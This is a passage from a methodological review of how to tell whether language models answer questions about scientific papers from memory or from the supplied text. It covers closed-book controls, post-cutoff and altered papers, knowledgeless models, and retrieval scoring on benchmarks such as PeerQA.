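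That division is doubtful because the study appears to count half of the *correct* answers to two-option questions as luck. Blind guessing would get half of all such questions right, including ones the models got wrong. GPT-5, for instance, answered 34 of them correctly, and the study attributes 17 of those to luck. If the test had 60 such questions, we would expect 30 correct answers from luck alone. The study reports that the models scored above 50% on these questions but doesn't give the number of questions, so a reader can't redo the calculation. If all the correct answers to two-option questions were luck, the part left for memory would be 5.1%.

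Even that part may not come from memory of the documents. GPT-5 correctly gave 1934 as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened, which looks like a remembered fact. It also correctly named the person who was US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in 2014, but that name was in the news for years, so the model could have learned it without seeing the document in the test.

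### Adding the title and abstract

The title and abstract can raise the score because the abstract contains the answer, because they help the model recall a paper from its training data, or because they indicate what sort of paper it is, which helps the model guess even if the paper wasn't in its training data. When Singh and colleagues added the title and abstract to the prompt, GPT-4o's average score rose from 48.5 to 50.6, but we can't tell from the increase alone which of these caused it.

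The most direct way to separate these effects is to give the model the title without the abstract. A title usually identifies the paper but seldom answers a question about its methods. If the score rises almost as much with the title alone as with both, the abstract's content can't be the main reason for the increase.

Another control is to give the model the abstract of a different paper on a similar subject. Suppose the question is "Which tool did the authors use to extract the text of the articles?" and the model answers "GROBID" when given PeerQA's abstract. If it gives the same answer with SCIDQA's abstract, it is probably relying on what such authors tend to do. The question must not name the paper, or the model will notice that the abstract doesn't match. The second paper should also be close in subject and date, since an abstract from an unrelated field could mislead the model and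 make the real one look more helpful than it is.

The tester can also remove the questions that the abstract answers, which people can identify by trying to answer from the abstract alone. Some of this work is already done for QASPER, whose question writers left out anything the abstract answered. A rise in the score on the remaining questions must come from recall or better guesses. This control is imperfect because an abstract can suggest an answer without stating it. For example, if the annotators are described as doctors, a model can easily guess whether they had medical training.

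In a made-up example with 100 questions, a model gets 10 right from the question alone, 13 with another paper's abstract, 19 with the correct title, and 28 with the correct title and abstract. The abstract answers 8 of the questions, and the model gets all 8 right with it but only 1 of them with just the title. Knowing the kind of paper seems to add about 3 correct answers, and having the correct title another 6. The abstract adds 9 more, including 7 to questions it answers outright. For the other 2, the abstract may have helped the model remember the paper or made the answer easier to guess.

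The 6 extra questions that the model answered correctly when given the title are the best sign in this example that it remembers the paper, though a descriptive title can also help a model guess. To rule out memory, the tester needs papers that the model can't have seen in training.

### What a closed-book score can tell us

If a model scores well above chance without the paper, it can answer many of the test's questions some other way. A high score with the paper is then weak evidence of reading, at least for those questions. Scoring well without the paper doesn't prove that the test was in the training data. The 190 questions that Moharir and colleagues dropped were about invented events, and a model can correctly state what the World Health Organization recommends without having been trained on any particular article. It also doesn't prove that the model ignores the paper when it has one,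 since the model may use the text and reach the same answer.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the test itself may have caused it. The prompt may not have required the model to guess, or may even have discouraged guessing, as the first one used by Chen and colleagues did. The questions may not have identified the paper, or the tester may have already used the same model to remove the questions it could answer. We need to rule out these causes before concluding that the model doesn't know the answers.

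If all of that holds and the score is still close to chance, most of the questions require information from the paper. If the model then answers correctly when given the text, the text must have helped, if only by reminding the model of something from training.

A closed-book score also applies only to the model that produced it. The three models in the *RECON* filter date from 2025, and *RECON*'s questions and case files are now public. A newer model may have been trained on them, so a tester has to repeat the closed-book run for each new model.

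## Telling memory from reading with new and altered papers

The closed-book setup shows which questions a model can answer without the paper, but not whether it answers from the text or from memory once it has the paper. To tell these apart, a tester needs cases in which memory and the text lead to different answers. One option is to use a paper that came out after the model's training ended, so the model has no memory of it. Another is to change a fact in an older paper, so the text contradicts what the model may remember.

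### Papers from after the cutoff

Some testers write questions only about papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Others ask the same kind of question about older and newer papers, and treat a lower score on the newer ones as a sign that memory helped with the older ones.

Both designs depend on dates, which are hard to establish. A journal may publish a paper months after it appears online as a preprint. For *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) wanted biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the cutoffs of all eight models they tested. They dated each study by its earliest appearance and dropped 95 candidates because of earlier preprints. They also found that some databases enter 1 January when they don't have the exact date. As *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out, a developer's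 stated cutoff isn't fully reliable either.

A new paper can also report an unsurprising finding. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, neutrally worded research questions from 2,131 of the new papers, but not the papers themselves. When a paper had found an effect, the model correctly predicted its direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. Its responses indicated that 85% of the findings were unfamiliar, but it still correctly predicted 81% of the effects among them. When a paper had found no effect, the model was right only 16% of the time because it usually predicted an effect.

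Using new papers can rule out memory of the paper, but a model may still guess answers from its knowledge of the field, so testers still need a closed-book run. Null results and exact figures are harder to guess, although about half of GPT-6 Sol's numerical guesses fell within the paper's 95% confidence interval.

Comparing scores on older and newer papers is even less reliable. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), which tests whether models can tell feasible claims in materials science from infeasible ones, found nearly identical scores for claims from before and after the models' cutoffs, and took this as evidence against contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that similar scores don't rule contamination out. The researchers had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions that take several steps to solve. Eight models, working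 without the papers, scored about 2 percentage points higher on average on papers from after their cutoffs. The researchers then blanked out some words in abstracts from the same kind of papers and asked models to fill them in. On this test, most scores were lower for papers from after the cutoff. On one set of papers, Llama 3.1 405B fell from 48.1% to 42.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 45.1% to 41.5%. On another set, the drops were only 0.7 to 2.3 points.

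The likely reason is that a question in the paper's own wording helps a model recall the paper, while a rewritten question doesn't. Zhang and colleagues checked this with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers from that data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The older papers may therefore have been in a model's training data even if it scores equally well on papers from before and after the cutoff.

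Models may score lower on newer papers because those papers are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove contamination. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, sorted its 40 tasks by difficulty and found no consistent advantage for older papers, though the groups were small. One agent scored 64.6 on older easy tasks and 42.1 on newer ones, but 12.2 on older hard tasks and 20.1 on newer ones.

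A paper also counts as new only until models with later training cutoffs are released. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of paper comprehension, used papers from 2024 for its final test to limit contamination, but the leading models of late 2026 have training cutoffs well after that. *RPC-Bench* also argues that memory can't be the main reason for high scores, since newer models don't always do better. This is weak evidence because models differ in many ways besides which papers they were trained on.

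### Search agents that already know the answer

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the same idea to search agents, language models that search the web and open pages over many steps. It first examined BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online. Without search tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

The researchers then removed every document that supported the answer from a fixed library and let agents search it. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%, and the average score of six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But an agent that trusted its guesses could have given them anyway and kept its closed-book score. Some agents may have dropped a correct answer after finding misleading documents, or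 declined to give an answer they couldn't confirm, as many users would want. The search records are better evidence for the paper's interpretation, because in more than half of the queries the key information first appeared in the model's reasoning and not in anything it had retrieved.

For the new test, annotators wrote 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the previous 90 days. The facts came from databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and the researchers left out well-known events. Other annotators looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they found any. They also dropped any question that one of three people solved within 30 minutes.

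Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop is 25 to 40 points according to the paper's abstract, but 14 to 36 points in its table of results. MiniMax M2.5, which had answered the most BrowseComp questions from memory, came last. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth.

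People solved 30% of a sample of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in general. This supports the view that memory had raised the BrowseComp scores, though recent and obscure pages might also be harder to find with the agents' search tool than with the one people used. The test is from May 2026, so the newest models may already have seen its facts in training.

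### Changing one number in a paper

Testers can alter published papers instead of finding new ones. Suppose a trial had 120 participants in two groups of 60. A tester changes the total to 80 and the group sizes to 40, in the methods section and wherever else the numbers appear. The tester then gives a model the altered paper and asks, "According to this paper, how many people took part?"

| Answer | Most likely explanation | Other possibilities |
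|---|---|---|
| 80 | The model used the altered text | A lucky guess, which is unlikely |
| 120 | The model remembered the original | The tester missed a mention of 120, or the model worked it out from another number |
| 80, with a note that the published trial had 120 | The model used the text and also remembered the original | The tester missed a mention of 120 |
| 40 | The model read the altered text but gave the size of one group | A guess |
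| 60 | The model remembered the size of one of the original groups | The tester missed a mention of 60 |
| 100 | The model guessed a typical number | It misread another figure |
| No answer | The model didn't find the number | It noticed a conflict and declined to choose |

The tester should also ask the question without the paper. If the model answers 120 without the paper but 80 with the altered paper, the text has overridden its memory. If it can't give the original number without the paper, an answer of 80 with the altered paper still shows that it used the text, but there was no remembered number to override.

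Many questions about papers will be of this second kind, because models can remember a paper without remembering its numbers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about each of 180 papers. The model said it recalled 14 of them, but when asked for the size of the main effect, it never came within 0.20 of the published value (on a scale where 0.2 is a small effect). To test whether a model relies on the text over its memory, the tester therefore has to select facts that the model can give correctly without the text.

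An LLM judge may also have memorized that the original trial had 120 participants and mark the altered paper's figure of 80 as wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies this kind of failure, in which the reference answer conflicts with what the judge learned in training. For sample sizes, a program can avoid the problem by checking whether the answer contains the reference number.

### Rewriting a whole test

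In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) automated the method for existing tests. They used four sets of questions about long documents. Three (HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue) require combining facts from several documents, and the fourth, MultiFieldQA, has questions about single documents.

They first looked for questions that a model might be answering from memory. They flagged a question if DeepSeek-R1 answered it correctly without the document, failed when they reworded it, or still gave the original answer after they changed the question so that that answer should be wrong. These tests flagged between 61% and 81% of each set, which is probably too many, since a model can fail on a reworded question for reasons other than memorization. Rewording also raised Phi-4's score on 2WikiMQA from 0.63 to 0.80.

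Next, the researchers located the evidence for each flagged question. A model answered the question and explained its reasoning, and a search program found the passages in the document most similar to the question, answer and reasoning. The researchers treated these passages as the evidence if the model could answer from them alone, and otherwise searched again.

Finally, a model wrote several versions of the evidence that contradicted the original, such as replacing "Dubai" with "Mars". The researchers chose among them using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They calculated the perplexity of the question alone minus its perplexity after each rewritten passage, and the passage with the largest difference replaced the original in the document. This formula favours the passage that makes the question easiest to predict, which isn't necessarily the one that most strongly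 contradicts the model's knowledge, although the researchers describe it that way.

The table shows exact-match scores before and after the rewrite.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.72 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.36 → 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 → 0.43 | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
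| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.36 |

The largest drops after the rewrite are mostly on HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, which models also answered best without the documents. GPT-4o, for instance, got 41% of HotpotQA right without them. This fits the explanation that memory had raised the scores. But the two smaller models did better on MuSiQue after the rewrite, so rewriting can also make a question easier.

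Rewriting the evidence can presumably also make questions harder for reasons unrelated to memory. When Fang and colleagues replaced the answers in HotpotQA with random alternatives, GPT-4o scored 0.49, close to the 0.45 it got with their chosen contradictions. Both versions change the answer, so a model relying on memory would fail on either. A version that rewords the evidence but keeps the facts would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting itself. Counting how many wrong answers match the original answers would also help, because a model that gives the original answer, "Dubai", is probably using memory, while one that names a third place is probably confused.

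### Altered abstracts and trial reports

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test with altered scientific text. Each item pairs an original abstract from a recent journal article with a version with altered results, and the task is to pick the original. The researchers counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Average accuracy was 81.4% for models and 63.4% for neuroscientists.

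Here the correct answer is the original, unlike in the sample-size example, so a model that had memorised the abstracts would do very well. Luo and colleagues found no sign of memorisation, and models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. When the models saw only the sentences with the results, their scores fell sharply, so they were also using the background and methods. BrainBench therefore measures how well a model can predict a result from the rest of the abstract, as in the later test of GPT-6 Sol, not whether it can report what a paper says. A high score also doesn't require anything like human reading, since *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order did well too.

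Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues tested whether models follow altered evidence (*Faithfulness vs. Safety*, 2026). They used 203 questions comparing medical treatments, with reports of the relevant trials, and replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They left the rest of each report unchanged, so a model that followed the report would reach the original conclusion about the new "treatment".

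The nine models mostly followed the altered text, even when the treatment was a toxic substance. One model calculated the benefit of a "ladder" in an HIV trial without comment, though another objected that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment. Telling the models to be sceptical made little difference, and even then no model chose "uncertain" more than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. The models, which included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer the strongest, but these results suggest that a model given a document will often follow it even when it has good reason not to.

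### When ignoring an edit is sensible

An edit can make a paper contradict itself. If the tester changes the number of participants from 120 to 80 in one sentence but leaves "60 patients in each group", a careful reader will add the two groups and answer 120, and the tester would then mistake good reading for memory. Changing every related number is difficult. If 42 of the 120 participants (35%) were women, the new number has to be 28 to keep the same percentage. The confidence intervals should also be about 1.2 times as wide, since their width depends on the square root of the sample size, and a result that was statistically significant might no longer be.

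Testers can reduce the problem by choosing facts that little else depends on, such as the name of a piece of software, and by having people check the edits. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) had annotators check altered findings and conclusions. They judged 91.3% of the changes to the papers' reasoning plausible, but disagreed about the edits to the text itself in 40% of cases for conclusions and 33% for findings. Subtle edits, such as changing 120 to 80, are probably also a better test than obvious ones, such as moving a building from Dubai to Mars. *MillStone* (2025) describes an earlier study, ConflictBank, in which plausible claims close to what models had already learned confused them more than obvious errors did.

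Another check is to make the same kind of edit in papers published after the model's training cutoff. The model can't remember the original numbers in those papers, so if it still fails to follow the edits, the likely cause is incoherent edits or poor reading. If it follows the edits in new papers but not in old ones, memory is the better explanation for the failures.

A model may also have good reason to reject a coherent edit. If it learned in training that the trial had 120 participants, it could reasonably treat an edited figure of 80 as a misprint. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that studies of conflicts between a document and a model's memory seem to contradict each other partly because they set different tasks. A model should follow the document when asked about the document's contents, and resist it when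 asked for the model's own knowledge. Adding "according to this paper" to a question makes the first task explicit.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) shows how much the instruction matters. Models were given questions about news events with short passages, some of which supported a false answer. When the prompt told OpenAI's o4-mini to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to settle conflicts with the answer it believed was correct, it gave the false answer for 33.9% of events from before its cutoff. The figure rose to 87.0% when the prompt told it to check whether the passage was reliable, but then to answer from the passage or abstain. For events after the cutoff, where o4-mini had little to remember, it gave the false answer 80.5% of the time even with the first prompt.

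o4-mini seems to rely on memory with one prompt and on the supplied text with the other. Reports of altered-text scores therefore need to include the exact prompt. Scoring also depends on which answer the tester wants. Lai and Huang want true answers, so they count an answer that follows the false passage as an error, but it would be correct in a reading test.

An even better answer would give the paper's number and mention that it looks wrong. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) scores these two behaviors separately. It uses only questions that all the tested models answer correctly from memory, gives the models a passage that supports a wrong answer, and records which answer each model picks and whether it points out the conflict.

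### Models with little to remember

Researchers can also train a model that knows very few facts, instead of altering the paper. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout one document but gets a new one in the next, so the model can learn how sentences work without learning much about any particular person. For comparison, they trained ordinary models of the same design on the same text with the names left in.

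The table gives accuracy in percent on two tests of factual questions, SQuAD and LAMA. The smaller model saw more training text.

| Model and test | Ordinary, no passage | Ordinary, with passage | Knowledgeless, no passage | Knowledgeless, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SQuAD | 39.7 | 50.5 | 1.9 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3B, LAMA | 40.3 | 46.8 | 3.8 | 49.8 |
| SmolLM 1.7B, SQuAD | 27.5 | 49.8 | 1.9 | 56.7 |
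| SmolLM 1.7B, LAMA | 33.8 | 38.9 | 3.7 | 45.6 |

The knowledgeless models could answer almost no questions without the passage, but did slightly better than the ordinary models with it. On SQuAD, the ordinary Llama model has a context gain of 10.8 points and the knowledgeless version has a gain of 52.0, although their scores with the passage are similar. A small context gain can therefore mean that a model can answer many of the questions from memory, rather than that it uses the passage poorly.

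The near-zero scores without a passage are less informative than they look, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions with placeholders. "Where was Marie Curie born?" becomes a question about an unnamed person, which no model could answer from memory. The scores with the passage don't have this problem, since the passage uses the same placeholders. But they come from small models that the researchers trained further on each test, so it's unclear whether the advantage would hold for models the size of today's leading ones.

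The researchers left numbers and dates in the training text, so a knowledgeless model could still learn that trials often have about 120 participants and guess that number. But connecting the number with a particular trial would be harder, because the names of the authors and the hospital would be missing.

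## Giving the model retrieved passages

In the retrieval setup, the score depends on both the program that searches the paper and the model that answers the question, and either can cause a wrong answer. Testers can assess the two separately by scoring the search on its own and by giving the model passages that people have marked as containing the answer.

### From the paper to the prompt

Suppose a tester wants to ask "Which tool did the authors use to extract the text of the articles?" about a paper of 11,723 tokens, the average length in PeerQA. The first step is to split the paper into passages, or chunks. According to *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), LaRA, a benchmark that compares retrieval with full text, uses chunks of 600 tokens by default, each overlapping the next by 100. A new chunk therefore starts every 500 tokens, and this paper yields 24 chunks. The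 overlap ensures that any stretch of up to 100 tokens is complete in at least one chunk. Without it, the sentence that names the tool, GROBID, could be split between two chunks.

Other testers divided papers differently. Baumgärtner and colleagues used the paper's own paragraphs. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, used chunks of at most 100 tokens, keeping sentences whole where possible. More of these small chunks fit into a prompt, but they can be hard to understand on their own. For example, "We then applied it to all the articles" doesn't help if the sentence that explains "it" is in another chunk.

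Next, a program ranks the chunks using BM25, which scores each word that a chunk shares with the question and adds up the scores. A word's score is the product of two numbers. The first is its weight, ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of chunks and *n* is the number that contain the word. If "extract" occurs in 3 of the 24 chunks and "articles" in 20, their weights are 1.97 and 0.20, so a match on "extract" counts about ten times as much. The second number rises with how often the word occurs in the chunk, levels off after a few occurrences, and is lower for long chunks.

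BM25 doesn't match synonyms. The sentence about GROBID in the PeerQA paper has "publication" where the question has "articles", so those words add nothing to the sentence's score. An embedding model can match them. It turns the question and each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search program then ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The tester can compute the chunks' lists in advance, so a new question takes little computation.

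A cross-encoder scores each chunk by processing it together with the question. This is slower because the model has to process every chunk again for each question, so testers often use it only to rerank the best results of a faster program. The top *k* chunks then go into the prompt.

### Scoring the search step

Recall at *k* is the share of a question's relevant passages that are among the first *k* results, averaged over all questions. If a question has four relevant passages and three are in the top ten, its recall at 10 is 0.75. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the first relevant passage. Each question scores 1 divided by that passage's position, and the MRR is the average. If the first relevant passage is in first place for one question, in fourth place for another and missing from the results for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.42.

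Recall matters more than MRR when a model gets all *k* passages. MRR suits a person who wants to go straight to the right paragraph, and Baumgärtner and colleagues chose it for such readers.

Neither number measures the share of questions for which the model has the evidence it needs. Suppose two questions have two relevant passages each. Recall is 50% if the search finds one passage for each question, and also if it finds both passages for one question and none for the other. The first result is better if either passage is enough for an answer, but the second is better if the model needs both. In PeerQA, 30% of the questions with marked evidence have it in more than one part of the paper, though these parts sometimes repeat the same information.

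### What a retrieval score is made of

For simplicity, suppose that the search either finds the evidence for a question or misses it. Every correct answer then belongs to one of these two groups, so

accuracy = P(found) × P(correct if found) + P(missed) × P(correct if missed).

Suppose the search finds the evidence for 70 of 100 questions, and the model answers 80% of those and 30% of the others correctly. Its accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. If a better search program finds the evidence for 85 questions, accuracy rises to 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 72.5%. Accuracy rises by only 7.5 points because, for each of the 15 additional questions, finding the evidence raises the model's chance of answering correctly from 30% to 80%.

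This assumes that the other two rates stay the same, which they may not. The extra 15 questions may be harder, since the weaker search program missed the evidence for them. If the tester finds more evidence by raising *k*, the prompt also contains more irrelevant text, which can lower the 80% rate.

Some of the correct answers counted in the last term may come from parametric knowledge. Without the evidence, a model may remember the paper, know what is usual in the field, make a lucky guess or find the answer in a passage that the annotators didn't mark. Consider a second system, whose search finds the evidence for only half the questions but whose model gets half of the rest right. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, the same as the first system's. On new papers that neither model remembers, the success rate without evidence might drop to 10% for both. The first system would then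 score 0.59 and the second 0.45. To notice this difference in advance, a tester has to report accuracy separately for questions where the search found the evidence and those where it didn't.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between retrieval and full text. With the full text, the evidence is always in the prompt, so the score is how often the model answers correctly from a long document. In the first example, full text scores higher than retrieval if that rate is above 65%, even if the model does a good deal worse than the 80% it gets when reading ten passages. To beat retrieval with the better search program, full text would need a rate above 72.5%.

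### Taking the search out with gold passages

Gold passages are those that human annotators marked as containing the answer. Putting these passages in the prompt removes search errors, so the score measures how well the model answers from them.

*Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) tested this on 2,257 papers from the social and behavioural sciences. The task was extraction rather than question answering. Given a finding from the abstract, a model had to locate the matching hypothesis in the body of the paper, then the statistical result that supports it. The table gives average F1 scores for four models.

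| Text in the prompt | Hypothesis | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Top 5 paragraphs | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Top 20 paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Top 5, with a specially trained search model and reranking | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Gold paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The models found more hypotheses with retrieved paragraphs than with the full text, and many more with the gold paragraph, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right paragraph. For statistical results, the models scored only 0.52 even with the gold paragraph. Koneru and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble with text that mixes words and numbers. They also note that some details were missing because they had removed tables and figures from the papers.

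The score gap between retrieved and gold paragraphs probably overstates how much search errors lower scores. In the gold condition for statistical results, the model also received the correct hypothesis, while in the other conditions it had to rely on the one it had extracted. A gold paragraph also narrows down which result the tester wants. In one published example, the annotators had marked a result about how often people mention others' basic mental states. The model extracted a real result about complex mental states from the same paper and lost points. With only the gold paragraph in the prompt, it would have had fewer results to confuse.

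Contrary to the averages, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted statistical results best from the full text, with an F1 of about 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the best retrieved paragraphs.

### PeerQA's search results

To build PeerQA, Baumgärtner and colleagues took every sentence that ended in a question mark from a large set of peer reviews. This gave them 17,910 questions, of which they kept 12,546 after rewriting and filtering. They then emailed the papers' authors, who either marked the relevant sentences in the published version and wrote an answer, or declared the question unanswerable. Of the 579 questions in the final collection, 112 are unanswerable. A professor on the team answered the questions for five papers whose authors they couldn't reach.

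Authors are the best available experts on their own papers, but some of their answers contain information that isn't in the paper, which no model could get from the text. GROBID also lost some of the marked passages, so the experiments used 383 of the 414 questions with marked evidence.

The table shows how well several search programs ranked paragraphs, with and without the paper's title in front of each one.

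| Search program | MRR | MRR with title | Recall at 10 | Recall at 10 with title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.429 | – | 0.639 | – |
| SPLADEv3 (shared and related words) | 0.454 | 0.473 | 0.666 | 0.685 |
| Dragon+ (embeddings) | 0.466 | 0.485 | 0.656 | 0.682 |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 0.349 | 0.362 | 0.557 | 0.534 |
| ColBERTv2 (one embedding per token) | 0.437 | 0.412 | 0.629 | 0.637 |
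| MiniLM (cross-encoder) | 0.472 | 0.484 | 0.647 | 0.671 |

Even the best programs left about a third of the relevant paragraphs out of their top ten results. BM25, which dates from the 1990s, scored less than five points below the best programs on both measures and higher than some of the embedding models.

Adding the paper's title to each passage usually helped by one to three points. This is a little surprising, since every passage gets the same title, so it can't directly favour one over another. Baumgärtner and colleagues think the title supplies context that a paragraph lacks. For example, it might help an embedding model interpret "our method" or an abbreviation. When they ranked single sentences instead, the title made little difference, perhaps because it outweighed the sentence. Sentences also gave lower scores overall, with a recall at 10 of 0.376 for SPLADEv3, but there are many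 more sentences than paragraphs to choose from.

The researchers also had GPT-4o answer from the full paper and cite the paragraphs it used. Its MRR was 0.543, higher than any search program's, so the first paragraph it cited was often relevant. Its recall was only 0.534, but the prompt had asked it to cite as few paragraphs as possible.

### PeerQA's answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues had the models answer using the paragraphs that SPLADEv3 ranked highest. They compared the models' answers with the paper authors' answers using ROUGE-L and a small LLM judge that scored correctness from 1 to 5.

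| Model | ROUGE-L: gold | ROUGE-L: top 10 | ROUGE-L: full text | Judge: gold | Judge: top 10 | Judge: full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 8k window | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 2.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, 32k window | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 3.17 | 3.14 | 3.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 3.42 | 3.25 | 2.98 |
| Command-R 34B | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 3.06 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 3.04 | 2.92 | 2.71 |
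| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.57 |

Most models did better with ten paragraphs than with the whole paper. Baumgärtner and colleagues name GPT-4o as the exception, because its scores stayed about level as the prompt grew and the judge's score rose slightly. The judge also gave the version of Llama 3 with the longer context window a higher score with the full text. The test wasn't fair to the other version, because the average paper doesn't fit into its 8,000-token window and the researchers had to cut off the rest.

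Length alone may not explain why the full text did worse. The researchers also tried the top 20, 50 and 100 paragraphs. A hundred paragraphs of about 117 tokens each would cover an average paper, so the top 100 must often have included most of the text. Yet GPT-3.5's ROUGE-L was 0.22 with the top 100, compared with 0.19 for the full text. This may be because the search put the best paragraphs near the start of the prompt, where models often use them better than in the middle.

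Gold passages, the paragraphs that the authors marked, gave every model its highest ROUGE-L but not always its highest score from the judge. GPT-4o scored 3.46 with gold passages and 3.57 with the full text. Gold passages are therefore not quite an upper limit, since the rest of the paper can help a model understand them.

In a separate test, the researchers told the models to reply "No Answer" if the text didn't contain the answer. With ten paragraphs, GPT-4o tried to answer only 52% of the answerable questions and declined 67% of the unanswerable ones. It tried 60% of the answerable questions with 50 paragraphs and 53% with the full text. GPT-3.5 was even more reluctant, trying just 25% with the full text. Mistral and Command-R had the opposite bias and often answered questions that the paper doesn't answer.

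Some of these refusals were reasonable. When the retrieved passages lack the evidence, "No Answer" is the right reply, but the test counts it as an error because the paper contains the answer. However, GPT-4o still declined nearly half of the answerable questions when given the full text, which includes the evidence.

### Why the lowest-scoring answers scored low

Baumgärtner and colleagues read the 80 lowest-scoring answers that GPT-3.5 gave with gold passages. The model didn't depend on a search to find these passages, so one might expect the low scores to come from misreading them.

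| What was wrong | Share of the answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the answer was correct but at least one score was low | 43.75% |
| The answer lacked details that the author had given | 12.5% |
| The model drew the wrong conclusion from the passage | 10% |
| The passage only implied the answer | 7.5% |
| The passage made no sense without other parts of the paper | 11.25% |
| The marked passage didn't support the author's answer | 12.5% |
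| The author's answer only pointed to a place in the paper | 3.75% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Only the third and fourth rows are clearly model errors, and together they make up 17.5%. In one of these cases, the passage describes two ways of combining two kinds of image data and states that the paper uses the second, but GPT-3.5 answered with the first. More than a quarter of the low scores came from problems with the marked passages or the authors' answers. For example, one question was whether the languages used to train certain speech models overlap with German. The marked passage mentions a German dataset, so GPT-3.5 said yes. The author's answer is no, because the researchers used the German data only in a later stage of training.

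The 43.75% comes from answers that the researchers sorted by the worst of several scores, so a correct answer entered the sample if just one scoring method failed on it. In 91% of these cases, another method had given the answer an above-average score. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly half of all low scores on PeerQA are wrong. These results support using several methods, but they also mean that differences of one or two hundredths of a ROUGE-L point between setups deserve little weight.

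Unreliable scoring may also explain why better search seems to matter less than expected. Across questions, the correlation between the search step's recall and the answer's score was never above 0.42, but the true relation could be stronger if the scores are noisy.

### A 2026 model on the same questions

*ScholarStack* repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen3.8-Max, and this time the model did best with the full text. The second column of the table shows how well the model separated answerable from unanswerable questions, measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups.

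| Text in the prompt | Answerability | ROUGE-L, author's answer | ROUGE-L, marked passages | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages | – | 0.150 | 0.161 | 301 |
| Top 10 passages | 0.606 | 0.142 | 0.156 | 1,864 |
| Top 20 passages | 0.627 | 0.149 | 0.184 | 3,481 |
| ScholarStack's extracted facts | 0.613 | 0.145 | 0.156 | 1,350 |
| Full text | 0.656 | 0.155 | 0.205 | 12,577 |

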